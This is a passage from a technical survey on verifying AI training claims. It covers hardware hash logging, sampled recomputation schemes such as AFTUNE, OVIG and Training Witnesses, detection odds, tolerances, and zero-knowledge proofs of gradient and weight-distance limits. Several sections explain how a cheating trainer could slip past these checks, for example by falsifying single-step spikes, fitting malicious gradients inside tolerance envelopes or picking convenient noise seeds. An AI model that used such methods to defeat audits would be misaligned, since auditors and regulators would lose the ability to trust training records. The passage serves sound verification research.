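Registering runs before they start helps to some extent. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the ledger keeps every plan the trainer posts, including plans for rejected runs. But the trainer may experiment freely before posting anything, and the ledger does not record those experiments. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because nobody can design a network without trying things out.

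An outsider has to watch the hardware to find undisclosed runs. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the specialised chips used for large-scale training save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer would have to use the records of its declared runs to account for every hash. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check for tampering, and governments would track who owns the chips so that nobody could train on a secret stock of them. Refusing to cooperate would count against the developer, as in a financial audit.

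Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a hash about once every ten days and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If a developer has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to catch runs of around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For runs 13 times as large, 60 would be enough, because more of the chips would hold evidence.

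Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that there is no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. The system is so large that using it to verify a claim about gradient norms would make sense only if governments built it for other reasons. Without it, a certificate should claim only that a particular registered run stayed within the limit.

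#### The deployed model

An auditor who has the deployed weights can compare them with the chain. In Liu and Sharma's system, the verifier computes the fingerprint of the released weights and checks that it appears in the record. Developers don't always release the last version, so the certificate should name the training step the released weights come from. If they come from step 90,000, a spike at step 95,000 did not affect them.

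Developers commonly round the weights to fewer bits before deployment to save memory, which gives a completely different hash, so a failure to match exactly is often innocent. The developer can record the conversion as another entry in the chain, with the hash before, the program used and the hash after. An auditor with the original weights can then run the same program and check the result.

The chain also needs entries for training after the main run. A language model usually goes through several such stages, and the chain should show that each started from the weights the previous one ended with. If a model keeps learning after deployment, the chain keeps growing, and the auditor has to compare the weights in use with the entry for that moment.

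## Recomputing a sample of the run

An auditor has to rerun training steps and compare the results to check whether the recorded gradient norms were accurate, because a hash chain can't establish that. Rerunning every step takes about as much compute as the original training, so most proposals have someone recompute only a small part of the run, which the developer can't predict. This will probably catch a developer who falsified a large share of the steps, but not one who falsified only a few.

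### From proof-of-learning to binary search

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) sets out the basic method, partly so that the owner of a stolen model can prove who trained it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples were in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random and measures how far the weights moved between consecutive saved states. For each pass through the data, the verifier then reruns the stretches with the largest moves, because a forger who invents saved states to avoid the work of training usually has to make a big jump somewhere to reach the final weights. A stretch passes if the rerun ends within a distance δ of the saved weights. The parties calibrate δ beforehand, because honest reruns also differ slightly.

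Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023. The developer keeps a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and the saved weights, and the regulator reruns parts of it. Cheating is harder to prevent here than in an ownership dispute, because the developer knows the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to fake a different one. To make faking riskier, the developer must commit to the transcript without knowing which tests the regulator will use. The tests would run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, to keep the developer's data and weights confidential.

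Also in 2023, Choi and colleagues used their finding about memorisation to design a test that takes less computation, so the auditor can apply it to every stretch. The test checks whether the weights saved after a stretch show unusually low loss on a small sample of its data, as they should. The auditor then reruns only the stretches that look suspicious. The whole procedure can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation. They measure the error in each rerun relative to how far the weights moved, so if a stretch moved the weights by 2 and the rerun ends 0.02 away from the saved state, the error is about 1%. They accept that these checks will almost certainly miss a deviation in only a few data points, which makes them poorly suited to finding a gradient spike that lasted one step.

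Other researchers soon constructed false records that passed the early versions of these checks.

In the scheme of Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, an auditor instead repeats the entire training. If the results differ, a binary search finds the step where the two runs parted:

1. The trainer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their saved weights and compare roots.
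2. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes for the two halves of the run and continue with the earlier half that differs.
3. They repeat this until they reach two neighbouring saved states, where they agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one.
4. A judge reruns only the steps between those two states.

With 100,000 saved states, the search takes 17 rounds. The judge needs very little computing power, and an auditor can't win just by claiming that the trainer cheated. If each entry also held the gradient norm, the search would expose even a single falsified spike. But the auditor has to pay for a full training run, and the search works only if two honest parties get exactly the same weights.

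### The cost of exact repeatability

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia graphics processor. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights, but runs on different types did not, even with the same software, random seed and data order. The types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so they divide long sums into different pieces and round at different points.

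Rounding off the last digits removes most of these differences but not all. For example, the sum of 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 lies almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers. A computer that adds them from left to right in 32 bits and then rounds to 16 bits gets 23.391, but it gets 23.375 if it adds the 0.2 before the 13.162813. Over thousands of training steps, such differences feed into later calculations and grow.

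To remedy this, both parties in the scheme compute in 64 bits and round each layer's result to 32. When a result is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer also records whether it was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds it the same way. This gave identical weights for every pairing of the three processors, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the compressed rounding log took up about 20 MB per step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded decisions. Nobody yet knows how to predict which ones the auditor will need.

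Copying rounding decisions also gives a trainer who knows the auditor's hardware a little freedom to choose among the models that different decisions produce. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these models differ far less from one another than models trained on the same data in a different order, and that the trainer therefore can't use this freedom to plant a chosen backdoor.

OPEN-1B's developers avoided the rounding log, but their exactly repeatable software runs at about a fifth of normal speed. Either the log or the slowdown may be impractical for a large commercial run, so the three systems below, all from 2026, let the original training run on ordinary hardware at close to its usual speed.

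### AFTUNE

*Trusting What You Cannot See* presents AFTUNE, a system for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they may not see. The check has to run on the provider's premises, inside trusted hardware. Running the whole job there would be far too slow. Training a small image model entirely inside trusted hardware took about 31 times as long as normal. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive training steps, so that one block fits in the trusted hardware's limited memory.

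1. The provider publishes a hash of the starting model, and the client supplies the data and settings.
2. During training, the provider hashes what crosses the edges of each block. These are the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the weights and optimizer state at the block's first and last steps. The client receives the hashes.
3. After training, the client picks blocks without having given the provider any hint of the choice.
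4. The trusted hardware loads a chosen block, checks the stored data against the hashes, reruns the block and compares the results within a tolerance.
5. The client learns only whether the block passed.

The output of each block is the input to the next, so a provider who falsifies one falsifies both. If every block passes, the whole run is correct to within the tolerance.

Recording added 11% to 28% to the training time for the language model Qwen3-14B and 18% to 36% for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the size of the blocks. Larger blocks mean fewer hashes and less overhead, but each block takes longer to check. On Qwen3-14B, checking a block of two layers and four steps in the trusted hardware took 30 seconds, and checking a block of four layers and sixteen steps took about two minutes. These checks can run in parallel and don't occupy the graphics processors.

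The paper calculates detection rates from the number of blocks each kind of cheating must touch. If the provider skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87.3% of the time. If the provider poisons 10% of the training examples, checking a random 20% of the blocks catches it only 35.9% of the time. Because false data has to enter through the first layers, a client who checks only the blocks that receive the data can raise this to 97.8% with half as many checks. Tampering with 10% of the weights at a single step may touch just one block, in which case checking half of all the blocks has a 50% chance of finding it.

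The client has to trust the trusted hardware and the published hash of the starting model, but not the processors that did the training or the staff who ran them.

### OVIG

*OVIG* is also for outsourced fine-tuning, but a committee with its own hardware does the rerunning. Since the committee's processors may differ from the provider's, the main problem is to tell honest rounding differences from cheating. The system solves this by measuring the honest differences first:

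1. The client publishes the starting model, data, settings and random seeds.
2. Someone trains honestly for a short stretch and reruns it on various processors. The paper used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For each entry of the gradient, the calibrator notes the largest difference between any rerun and the original.
3. The calibrator sorts these differences into percentiles and multiplies them by a safety factor of 3. The result is an envelope. It limits, for example, how large the median difference may be, how large the 90th percentile may be and how large the very largest may be.
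4. The provider trains, saves the weights at intervals of up to 2,000 steps and commits to all of them at the end.
5. A random number that did not exist before the commitment selects a few intervals.
6. Committee members rerun each selected interval from its first saved state. They then compute the gradient on one batch twice, using the weights their rerun ended with and the weights the provider saved.
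7. If the differences between these two gradients fit inside the envelope at every percentile, the interval passes. If any interval fails, the provider loses its fee and a deposit.

The envelope covers gradients because clipping and scaling can hide a deviation in the weights. It uses percentiles because a single overall distance can miss a large change in a small group of entries.

The tests covered a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. With the settings fixed and without the safety factor, the envelope wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of 3,000 honest steps. Honest differences shrink as training goes on, so an envelope calibrated on the first 100 steps is, if anything, too loose later. The envelope is less reliable when the task changes. One calibrated on mathematics data rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on general instructions, even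 with the safety factor.

In the attack tests, the provider left out a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, lowered the numerical precision or altered the inputs. The check caught all of these in every interval it examined. Another attacker, who knew the envelope, added as much of a malicious gradient as would fit inside it. Without a check, this attack changed Qwen3-4B's answer on 86 of 100 targets, and with the envelope it changed none. When the check instead limited the distance between the final weights, as in proof-of-learning, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets with intervals of 2,000 steps.

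Checking 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration. This figure comes from a modelled run of a million steps in which the provider trains only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, so it may not carry over to full training. The client has to trust that the calibration was honest, that most committee members are honest and that the provider cares about losing money. The committee also sees the data and the weights, which rules the method out for many commercial models.

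### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma have the developer's own machine do the rerunning, which largely avoids disagreements between different types of processor. Their logging program records its fingerprints of each update and then decides whether to challenge the update:

1. Before training, the developer's code for one update is compiled into a sealed program, whose hash goes into the record.
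2. After each update, the logging program computes a random-looking number from the record so far, which already includes the fingerprints for that update.
3. If the number falls below a threshold, which happens for about 1% of updates, the logging program restores the earlier weights and optimizer state and runs the sealed program again.
4. It compares the new fingerprint and optimizer state with the recorded ones and adds the result to the record.

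The verifier reads the record once, on an ordinary processor, without retraining anything. It checks that the logging program followed the rule for making challenges and that every challenge passed.

The experiments used language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At 2 billion, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. Liu and Sharma secretly replaced, added or removed training sequences, and the detection rates closely matched the rates they had calculated. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but the verifier could still detect every alteration that meaningfully changed the model's outputs.

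Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. A challenge compares only one weight out of up to 2 billion, so it would probably miss a false update that left the fingerprint unchanged, if a developer found one. The verifier also has to trust the logging program, since a developer who could alter or imitate it could invent the whole record, including the challenges. The verifier has to issue a single-use number for each run and count an abandoned run as a failure, or the developer could start again whenever a challenge hit a false update.

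### From a checked computation to a checked metric

All three systems test whether the developer carried out the agreed training. A developer can do that and still report a false gradient norm. Suppose the raw norm at some step is 40 and the clipping threshold is 1.0. If the developer logs the raw norm as 1.0, rerunning the step will still reproduce the recorded weights, and no one will catch the false entry unless they also compare the norms.

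To certify a metric, the parties have to make it part of the computation being checked. The developer records its value for every step before anyone chooses which steps to check. Whoever reruns a step recomputes the value using the agreed definition and compares it with the recorded one.

In Liu and Sharma's system, the developer can make the norm an output of the sealed program. Each challenge then recomputes the norm, and the record holds one more number per step.

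The committee in *OVIG* compares gradients only at the end of an interval. It runs the other 1,999 steps to get there, so it could also compute the gradient norm at each one and check it against the log. But small differences build up over those steps, and the tolerance for the norm has to allow for them.

In AFTUNE, each block contains only some of the layers, but the global norm covers all of them. The squared global norm is the sum of the layers' squared norms, so the developer can record one squared norm per block and step. The client can check the sum at every step without rerunning anything and have the trusted hardware recompute a sample of the blocks' norms. If the sum is correct but the global norm is false, at least one block's norm must also be false. There may be only one, so finding it takes more checks. Clipping by the global norm also makes each layer's update depend on all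 the others, so the trusted hardware needs the recorded global norm before it can rerun a block.

Checking a norm's ratio to its moving average requires no further reruns once the log contains every norm, because anyone can recompute the average from the log. Checking weight distance, or output entropy on fixed prompts, requires only a saved state.

### The chance of catching a breach

If the developer has committed to a value for every step, the auditor should begin by comparing all of them with the limit. A computer can do this for a million gradient norms in well under a second. The comparison finds every breach that the developer recorded, including a spike that lasted one step. Recomputation is for finding breaches that the developer hid by recording a false value, and it detects a false value only if the auditor recomputes that step.

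Suppose a fraction f of the steps broke the limit and the developer falsified all of those entries. A step chosen at random is one of them with probability f, so the chance that n random checks all miss is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − f).

With f = 0.01, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 checks are enough. If only ten entries in a run of a million steps are false, an auditor who checks a fraction q of the steps misses each false entry with probability 1 − q, and misses all ten with probability of about (1 − q)¹⁰. Reducing this to 0.05 requires q = 0.259, or about 259,000 checks.

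| False entries in a million steps | Chance that 1,000 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2,990 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 950,000 |

Sampling therefore works well for catching departures that last. If a model's weights drifted past their limit and stayed there for the final 5% of the run, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling is unreliable for verifying that a gradient norm never exceeded its limit, because a spike can last a single step. Logging the largest norm so far doesn't help, because a developer can hide a spike by falsifying the maximum at that one step, and every later step then correctly carries the false maximum forward.

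The same arithmetic applies when the system, rather than the auditor, chooses the steps. If Liu and Sharma's program challenges 1% of updates, a single false update goes unchallenged 99% of the time. They argue that a cheating developer would need about 100 full training runs to get past the challenges by luck, but that figure holds only for a developer with around 460 false updates per run.

When intervals are long, the chance of catching a spike depends on how the spikes are distributed. In a run of a million steps with intervals of 2,000, checking 5% means rerunning 25 of 500 intervals. If ten hidden spikes fall in ten different intervals, the committee has a 40% chance of catching at least one. If all ten fall in the same interval, the chance is 5%, although the committee recomputes 50,000 steps either way. Spikes often cluster, so an auditor looking for them should prefer many short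 intervals to a few long ones.

An auditor can also choose steps that look suspicious. Jia and colleagues' rule of checking the largest weight changes first would help if a spike moved the weights unusually far. Clipping limits that movement, but OPEN-1B's ceiling of 1.0 was almost eight times its median gradient norm, so a clipped spike could still have produced a noticeably large update. A jump in the loss soon afterwards is another clue. Targeted checks can greatly improve the odds of catching a spike, as they do for poisoned data in AFTUNE, but the auditor can't quantify the improvement without knowing how often hidden spikes leave such traces.

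#### False alarms and penalties

More checks also make an honest developer more likely to fail at least one. If each check wrongly fails 0.433% of the time, independently of the others, 299 checks produce at least one false alarm in 73% of honest runs. At 1.1%, the figure is 96%. The safety factor in *OVIG* makes false alarms much rarer, and with it the envelope rejected no honest intervals in the main attack tests. Still, a single failed check should lead to a second rerun, preferably on the type of processor that the developer used, before anyone concludes that the developer cheated.

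A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but only if a cheat is more likely to fail the audit than an honest provider. In one cost estimate, *OVIG* requires a deposit of about $490 if the committee checks 5% of the intervals and about $2,440 if it checks 1%. The paper assumes that an honest provider fails 0.5% of the time, while one false entry in a million steps has a 0.1% chance of being found in 1,000 checks. No deposit would deter that false entry, because raising the deposit costs honest providers more than it costs cheats.

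### Values close to the limit

Suppose the log gives a gradient norm of 1.289, the limit is 1.290 and the auditor's machine gets 1.2905. The developer may have been honest, since two machines can easily disagree in the last digits. To decide such cases, the parties need a figure e for the largest difference that an honest rerun can produce. If r is the recorded value, c the recomputed one and L the limit, then:

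- if r and c differ by more than e, the record is false, whatever the limit;
- if they agree and c is at most L − e, the step stayed within the limit;
- if they agree and c is above L + e, the step broke it;
- if they agree and c lies in between, the comparison can't settle the matter.

With e = 0.002, the example is undecided. The auditor can try to shrink e by starting from the nearest saved weights, because errors build up over a long rerun. In AFTUNE's tests, errors were larger for blocks that covered more steps or layers. Using the developer's type of processor or an exactly repeatable version of the software also helps.

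If none of this is practical, the parties can agree to accept a recorded value if the recomputed one is within e of it. This rule is simple, but it lets a developer whose true norm was 1.292 record 1.290 and pass. The auditor has then verified that the norm at the checked steps was at most L + e. A regulator who needs the limit to hold exactly can require every recorded value to be at most L − e.

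The parties can estimate e as *OVIG* does, by rerunning honest steps on several types of processor, but they should compare the metric itself. For two gradients g and g′, the norms can't differ by more than the length of the difference between them:

| ‖g‖ − ‖g′‖ | ≤ ‖g − g′‖.

This converts a limit on gradient differences into a very loose limit on the error of the norm. If 25 million entries may each differ by 0.000001, the right-hand side can be as large as 0.005. Many of the errors probably cancel, so the measured e should be much smaller. When a norm is divided by its recent average, the two relative errors can add. If each is at most 0.1%, the check can't determine whether ratios between about 9.98 and 10.02 exceed a limit of 10.

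Rounding error hardly matters for gradient spikes. OPEN-1B's worst step was about 53 times the median norm, and no rounding error could bring that down to 10 times. Rounding matters far more for limits that the program enforces. If gradients are clipped at 1.0, every clipped step has a norm of almost exactly 1.0, and an accurate rerun will sometimes give 1.0000001. An auditor who applied the limit literally would fail a large share of honestly computed steps, so the certificate should state a tolerance, such as "at most 1.0, to within 0.001".

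A tolerance also lets some cheating go undetected. *Trusting What You Cannot See* examined models answering requests in a common 16-bit format and found that honest rounding differences were often as large as deliberate changes that altered the model's answer, so no threshold could separate the two. In 32-bit arithmetic, the honest differences were thousands of times smaller, and a threshold worked. The parties should therefore fix the numerical format, e and the limit before the run, since a developer who could choose e afterwards could make it large enough for any false entry to pass.

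## Zero-knowledge proofs that a limit was kept

Rerunning a sample of steps requires somebody to see the weights and data, or both sides to trust a piece of hardware, and it will usually miss a false entry at a single step. A zero-knowledge proof can remove both weaknesses. The developer commits to the data and weights and publishes a short proof that the committed values satisfy a stated set of equations. Anyone can check the proof without learning the values. If the equations cover every step, a developer whose run broke the limit even once cannot produce a valid proof. The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to produce the proof, which depends mostly on the metric's inputs.

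### Turning a metric into equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the developer first multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds it. With a scale of 1,000, the gradient (0.3, 0.4) becomes (300, 400), and a limit of 1.0 on its norm becomes 1,000. The proof doesn't need a square root, because the norm is within the limit exactly when

300² + 400² ≤ 1,000².

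The left side is 250,000 and the right side is 1,000,000. To prove the inequality, the developer shows that the difference, 750,000, fits into 20 binary digits. Each digit b has to satisfy b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. If the norm were slightly over the limit, the difference would be negative, and modulo a large prime it would become a positive number far too large for 20 digits.

The prime also has to be larger than the sum of squares. Suppose the values have 24 binary digits after the point and the prime is 2⁶¹ − 1. A squared norm of 8,192 is then stored as 2⁶¹, which equals 1 modulo this prime, so the proof would treat a gradient norm of 90.5 as almost zero. The developer has to use a larger prime or prove that the stored sum stayed below the prime.

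A real gradient has billions of entries, and the verifier can't add up their squares one by one. The sumcheck protocol replaces the addition with a few short exchanges. Take the gradient (3, 4) and the claim that its squares add up to 25:

1. The developer commits to the line f(x) = 3 + x, which passes through both entries, since f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 4.
2. The developer sends the polynomial p(x) = 9 + 6x + x², which should equal f(x)².
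3. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 9 + 16 = 25.
4. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, and the developer opens the commitment at that point: f(7) = 10. Since p(7) = 100 = 10², the claim passes.

A developer who claimed 24 would need a different polynomial in step 2, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. The verifier chooses x from about 2⁶¹ values, so it will almost certainly pick one that exposes the false claim. Each doubling of the number of entries adds a round, so OPEN-1B's 1.61 billion weights would take 31 rounds. The zero-knowledge version adds random masks to hide what these messages would reveal. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources such proofs require, lists sumcheck, commitments and table lookups as the three building blocks that dominate proofs of neural networks.

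Fields's spike ratio requires the norm itself, because it averages norms, not their squares. The developer can supply a whole number r and prove that r² ≤ S < (r + 1)², where S is the sum of squares. For S = 250,000, only r = 500 works. The moving average and the comparison with 10 then take only a few multiplications and additions.

Entropy also needs logarithms and exponentials, which are expensive to express through addition and multiplication. The two sides instead agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair used in the calculation appears in the table. Some algebra reduces the number of lookups. If the network gives token i the score sᵢ and Z is the sum of all the e^(sᵢ), the output entropy in nats is

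H = log Z − (s₁e^(s₁) + s₂e^(s₂) + …)/Z.

For OPEN-1B's vocabulary, this takes 128,256 exponentials but only one logarithm. KL divergence is computed similarly from two sets of scores, and weight distance is another sum of squares.

So far, nothing shows that the committed vector is the real gradient. A developer could commit to (0.3, 0.4) at a step where the real gradient was (24, 32) and prove that the committed vector has a norm of 0.5. The proof must therefore also cover how the gradient was calculated. For a model with one weight w that predicts wx and has the loss (wx − y)²/2, the gradient is (wx − y)x, which is 3 when w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5. The proof must include this equation and show that w, x and y match the committed weights and data.

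In a large language model, the forward and backward passes that compute the gradient take roughly three multiplications per weight for every token in the batch, while computing the gradient's norm takes one per weight in total. With a million tokens in the batch, the gradient takes about three million times as many multiplications as its norm.

### VeriDP

The closest existing system to a certified gradient bound comes from privacy research. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the model. The developer computes a separate gradient for each training example, clips any whose norm exceeds a ceiling C, averages all the gradients and adds random noise. Clipping and noise usually make the model less accurate, so a developer has a motive to skip them.

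The protocol works like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a secret random number, and publishes C, the noise level and the other settings.
2. For each batch, the developer proves that every example belongs to the committed dataset and that its gradient is correct.
3. The developer proves that the program clipped each gradient g correctly, multiplying it by the smaller of 1 and C/‖g‖. In the tests, C was 10.
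4. The developer proves the average, the noise and the weight update. The noise comes from a seed that depends on the secret number, the step and the dataset, so the developer can't pick convenient noise as training goes along.
5. The proof for each step also confirms the proof for the step before, so the verifier checks only the last one.

The recursion in step 5 is what sampling lacks, because a single false step anywhere in the run would spoil the final proof. The verifier's work doesn't grow with the length of the run either. The developer's does, as these results for 20 batches of 32 images on a single processor core show:

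| Network | Weights | Proving time | Final proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected layers | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3.9 KB | 3.2 ms |
| Small convolutional network | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 4.1 KB | 2.4 ms |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 4.1 KB | 5.0 ms |

ResNet-18 took about 8.4 seconds per image in these tests, so one pass through its 50,000 training images would take almost five days. The main barrier to larger tests is memory use, which reached 4.3 GB for ResNet-18.

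These times seem to leave out the slowest part, which is proving that every gradient is correct. The protocol requires this proof, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues list only four proofs per batch when they describe their measurements, for clipping, averaging, noise and the weight update. The timings also suggest that the gradients went unproved. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and from the layer sizes, the small convolutional network needs about 42 times as many multiplications per image as the fully connected one. But its proofs took only four times as long, in line with its number of weights. If the gradients went unproved, the measured times cover proving that a developer clipped certain vectors, but not proving that those vectors were the real gradients.

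A developer could also exploit the noise by trying many secret numbers before committing to the one that gives the most convenient noise. To prevent this, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest publishing the commitment before training begins and mixing in randomness from an outside source.

VeriDP proves that a limit was enforced, however large the raw gradients were. To prove a limit on the raw norm instead, the developer would only have to drop the multiplication in step 3 and prove that ‖g‖² ≤ C² for the raw gradient. If every example's gradient has a norm of at most 10, so does their average, so a limit on the examples also covers the batch. But the certificate must state that the norm is measured before noise is added. In VeriDP's formula, the noise has a standard deviation of 11 for each weight, so even in the smallest network the noise vector has a length of about 3,500.

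### Limits on updates and weight changes

In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues extend VeriDP to this setting. Each client proves that it clipped and added noise at every local step, and the server checks the proof before using the client's weights. The client sends one proof per round, no matter how many steps it took.

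A server may also want to limit the norm of a client's whole update. If 100 clients count equally and one multiplies its update by 100, that client moves the average as far as if it were the only participant. A server that receives unencrypted weights, as in VeriDP, can measure the norm itself. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when clients encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the total.

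Such a proof can take far less computation than a proof of training, because the client doesn't have to show where the update came from. The vector in the proof is the one that goes into the average, so the limit holds for the shared model even if the client made the numbers up. The proof does not rule out a small but harmful update.

A limit on how far fine-tuning moved a model has the same advantage, since it concerns only two sets of weights. An auditor who has both can simply subtract them. For auditors who may not see the weights, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose a proof that the weight distance is at most ε:

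1. The provider of the base model commits to its weights, and whoever fine-tunes it commits to the new ones.
2. Public randomness produces m lists of plus and minus signs, with one sign per weight.
3. For each list, the fine-tuner adds up all the weight changes with those signs. Changes of 0.3 and 0.4 with the signs plus and minus give z = −0.1.
4. The fine-tuner proves that each z is correct and lies between −τ and τ, without revealing it.

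The number of lists and the threshold are

m = 4 log(1/δ)/ε², rounded up, and τ = ε · √(2 log(2m/δ)),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. The soundness theorem states that a change that passes has a norm of at most ε · √(log(2m/δ)/log(1/δ)), except with probability δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give 19 lists and a threshold of 4.06, and the theorem's limit is 1.34.

The theorem can't be right. If the fine-tuner changes one weight by 4 and leaves the rest alone, every z is 4 or −4. Both values are inside the threshold, so the change always passes, even though its norm is three times the theorem's limit. The theorem also fails when the change is spread evenly over many weights. A change with a norm of 1.34 then passes about 95% of the time, when the theorem allows 1%, and the norm has to reach about 3.3 before the test catches 99% of such changes.

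The soundness proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. The inequality is a standard result that a small change rarely produces a large z, which is why honest fine-tuners pass. But the proof has to show that a large change rarely produces only small values of z, which doesn't follow from that result. The fuller version in the appendix has the same error.

The experiments don't settle the matter. Shang and colleagues report that their test rejected 498 of 500 evenly spread changes with a norm of 1.5ε. With the 40 lists and δ = 0.005 they used, the published threshold is 4.40ε, which should have rejected about 13% of the changes. The prototype therefore seems to have used a different threshold. The formula for m, the number of lists, is also odd. It gives fewer lists as ε grows, so changing the units of the weights would change the strength of the test. For the limit of ε = 3 in their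 trial on the language model GPT-2, the formula gives 3 lists, but they used 40.

Both obvious repairs look practical. The fine-tuner could prove a limit on the average of the z² values, because the expected value of that average is the squared norm of the change, however the change is spread. With 800 lists, the typical error in the norm would be at most about 2.5%. Alternatively, the fine-tuner could prove the exact sum of squares. Shang and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose method would take about 11 hours for one block of 16.8 million weights, compared with 19 seconds for their own method. But sumcheck is much better suited to sums. VeriDP's clipping proofs, which include a sum of squares over 11.2 million entries, took 45 seconds per batch. If that speed carries over, an exact proof for the 16.8-million-weight block should take little more than a minute.

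Shang and colleagues also give proofs that a change has low rank, meaning that a few vectors describe it, or that it touches only a few weights. The arguments for these proofs look sound, but neither property limits drift. For example, adding 1,000 to every entry of a matrix is a rank-one change. In the GPT-2 trial, which combined all three kinds of limit, the proof for 124 million weights took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, although the prototype simulated part of the cryptography.

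### What it costs to prove a training step

A limit on gradient norms has no such shortcut. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves every step of a training run and combines the proofs into one. For an image network with 10 million weights and batches of 16, each step took 15 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.63 MB, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds regardless of the run's length. At that speed, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take 2.3 years, even for a network less than a hundredth of OPEN-1B's size.

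Newer systems handle much larger models by proving less. VeriLoRA covers LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a language model and trains only small matrices added to it. Xia and colleagues, one of whom helped develop VeriLoRA, list its published proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. In their own tests on a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of text and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, about 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the training step itself. With 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens, the proof took 327 seconds and needed 45 GB of memory, more than a 40 GB graphics processor has.

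A thousand steps of the 7-billion-weight model with the longer text would therefore take about 70 hours to prove, which a developer might accept for a medical or legal model. Proving a limit on the gradient norm as well should take little extra computation, since the proof already covers the gradients. The norm would include only the gradients of the added matrices, because the frozen weights are not updated.

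Developers don't have to prove the whole training run if the claim concerns only the finished model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, show how to prove that a trained model is close to the best possible one, using a statement whose size doesn't depend on the number of training steps. They object to proofs of the whole run because a developer can pick a random seed that biases the model and then truthfully prove that training followed the rules. But their method works only for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, which excludes neural networks.

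For language models, Xia and colleagues describe zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The proof took 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion weights. An output-entropy floor or a limit on output drift would need a similar proof, because both depend only on forward passes through the saved model. A past gradient norm can't be proved this way, because the finished weights don't determine it.

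### Proofs and rounding

Graphics processors train neural networks in floating point, which stores a number's leading digits and a separate exponent, so very small numbers keep their precision. VeriDP and VeriLoRA prove calculations in fixed point, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. The difference hardly matters for the gradient norm alone. Given OPEN-1B's median gradient norm of 0.129, a typical entry would be about 0.000003. Fixed point with 24 binary digits after the point records an entry of that size to within 1%, and most of the rounding errors cancel in the sum.

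Rounding differences matter more over a whole run, because they grow from step to step and the fixed-point run would end at a different model from the developer's. The developer could avoid this by training in the same arithmetic as the proof, but Xia and colleagues list this as an open problem because nobody yet knows whether such formats preserve accuracy in training.

Proving the floating-point calculation directly takes a lot of computation because rounding makes the usual shortcuts unreliable. For example, a verifier can check a matrix product AB = C with far less work than recomputing it by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. In exact arithmetic, the two always agree if C is correct. In floating point, the two calculations add terms in different orders and round differently, so a correctly computed C can fail the check.

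Some recent theory allows for rounding error in the proof. In 2025, Bitan and colleagues published a version of sumcheck that tolerates approximate arithmetic. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea from single sums to layered calculations made of additions and multiplications. Both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier always accepts an honest prover's answer, which is within some distance Δ₀ of the exact result, and almost always rejects a dishonest prover's answer if it is off by more than a larger distance Δ.

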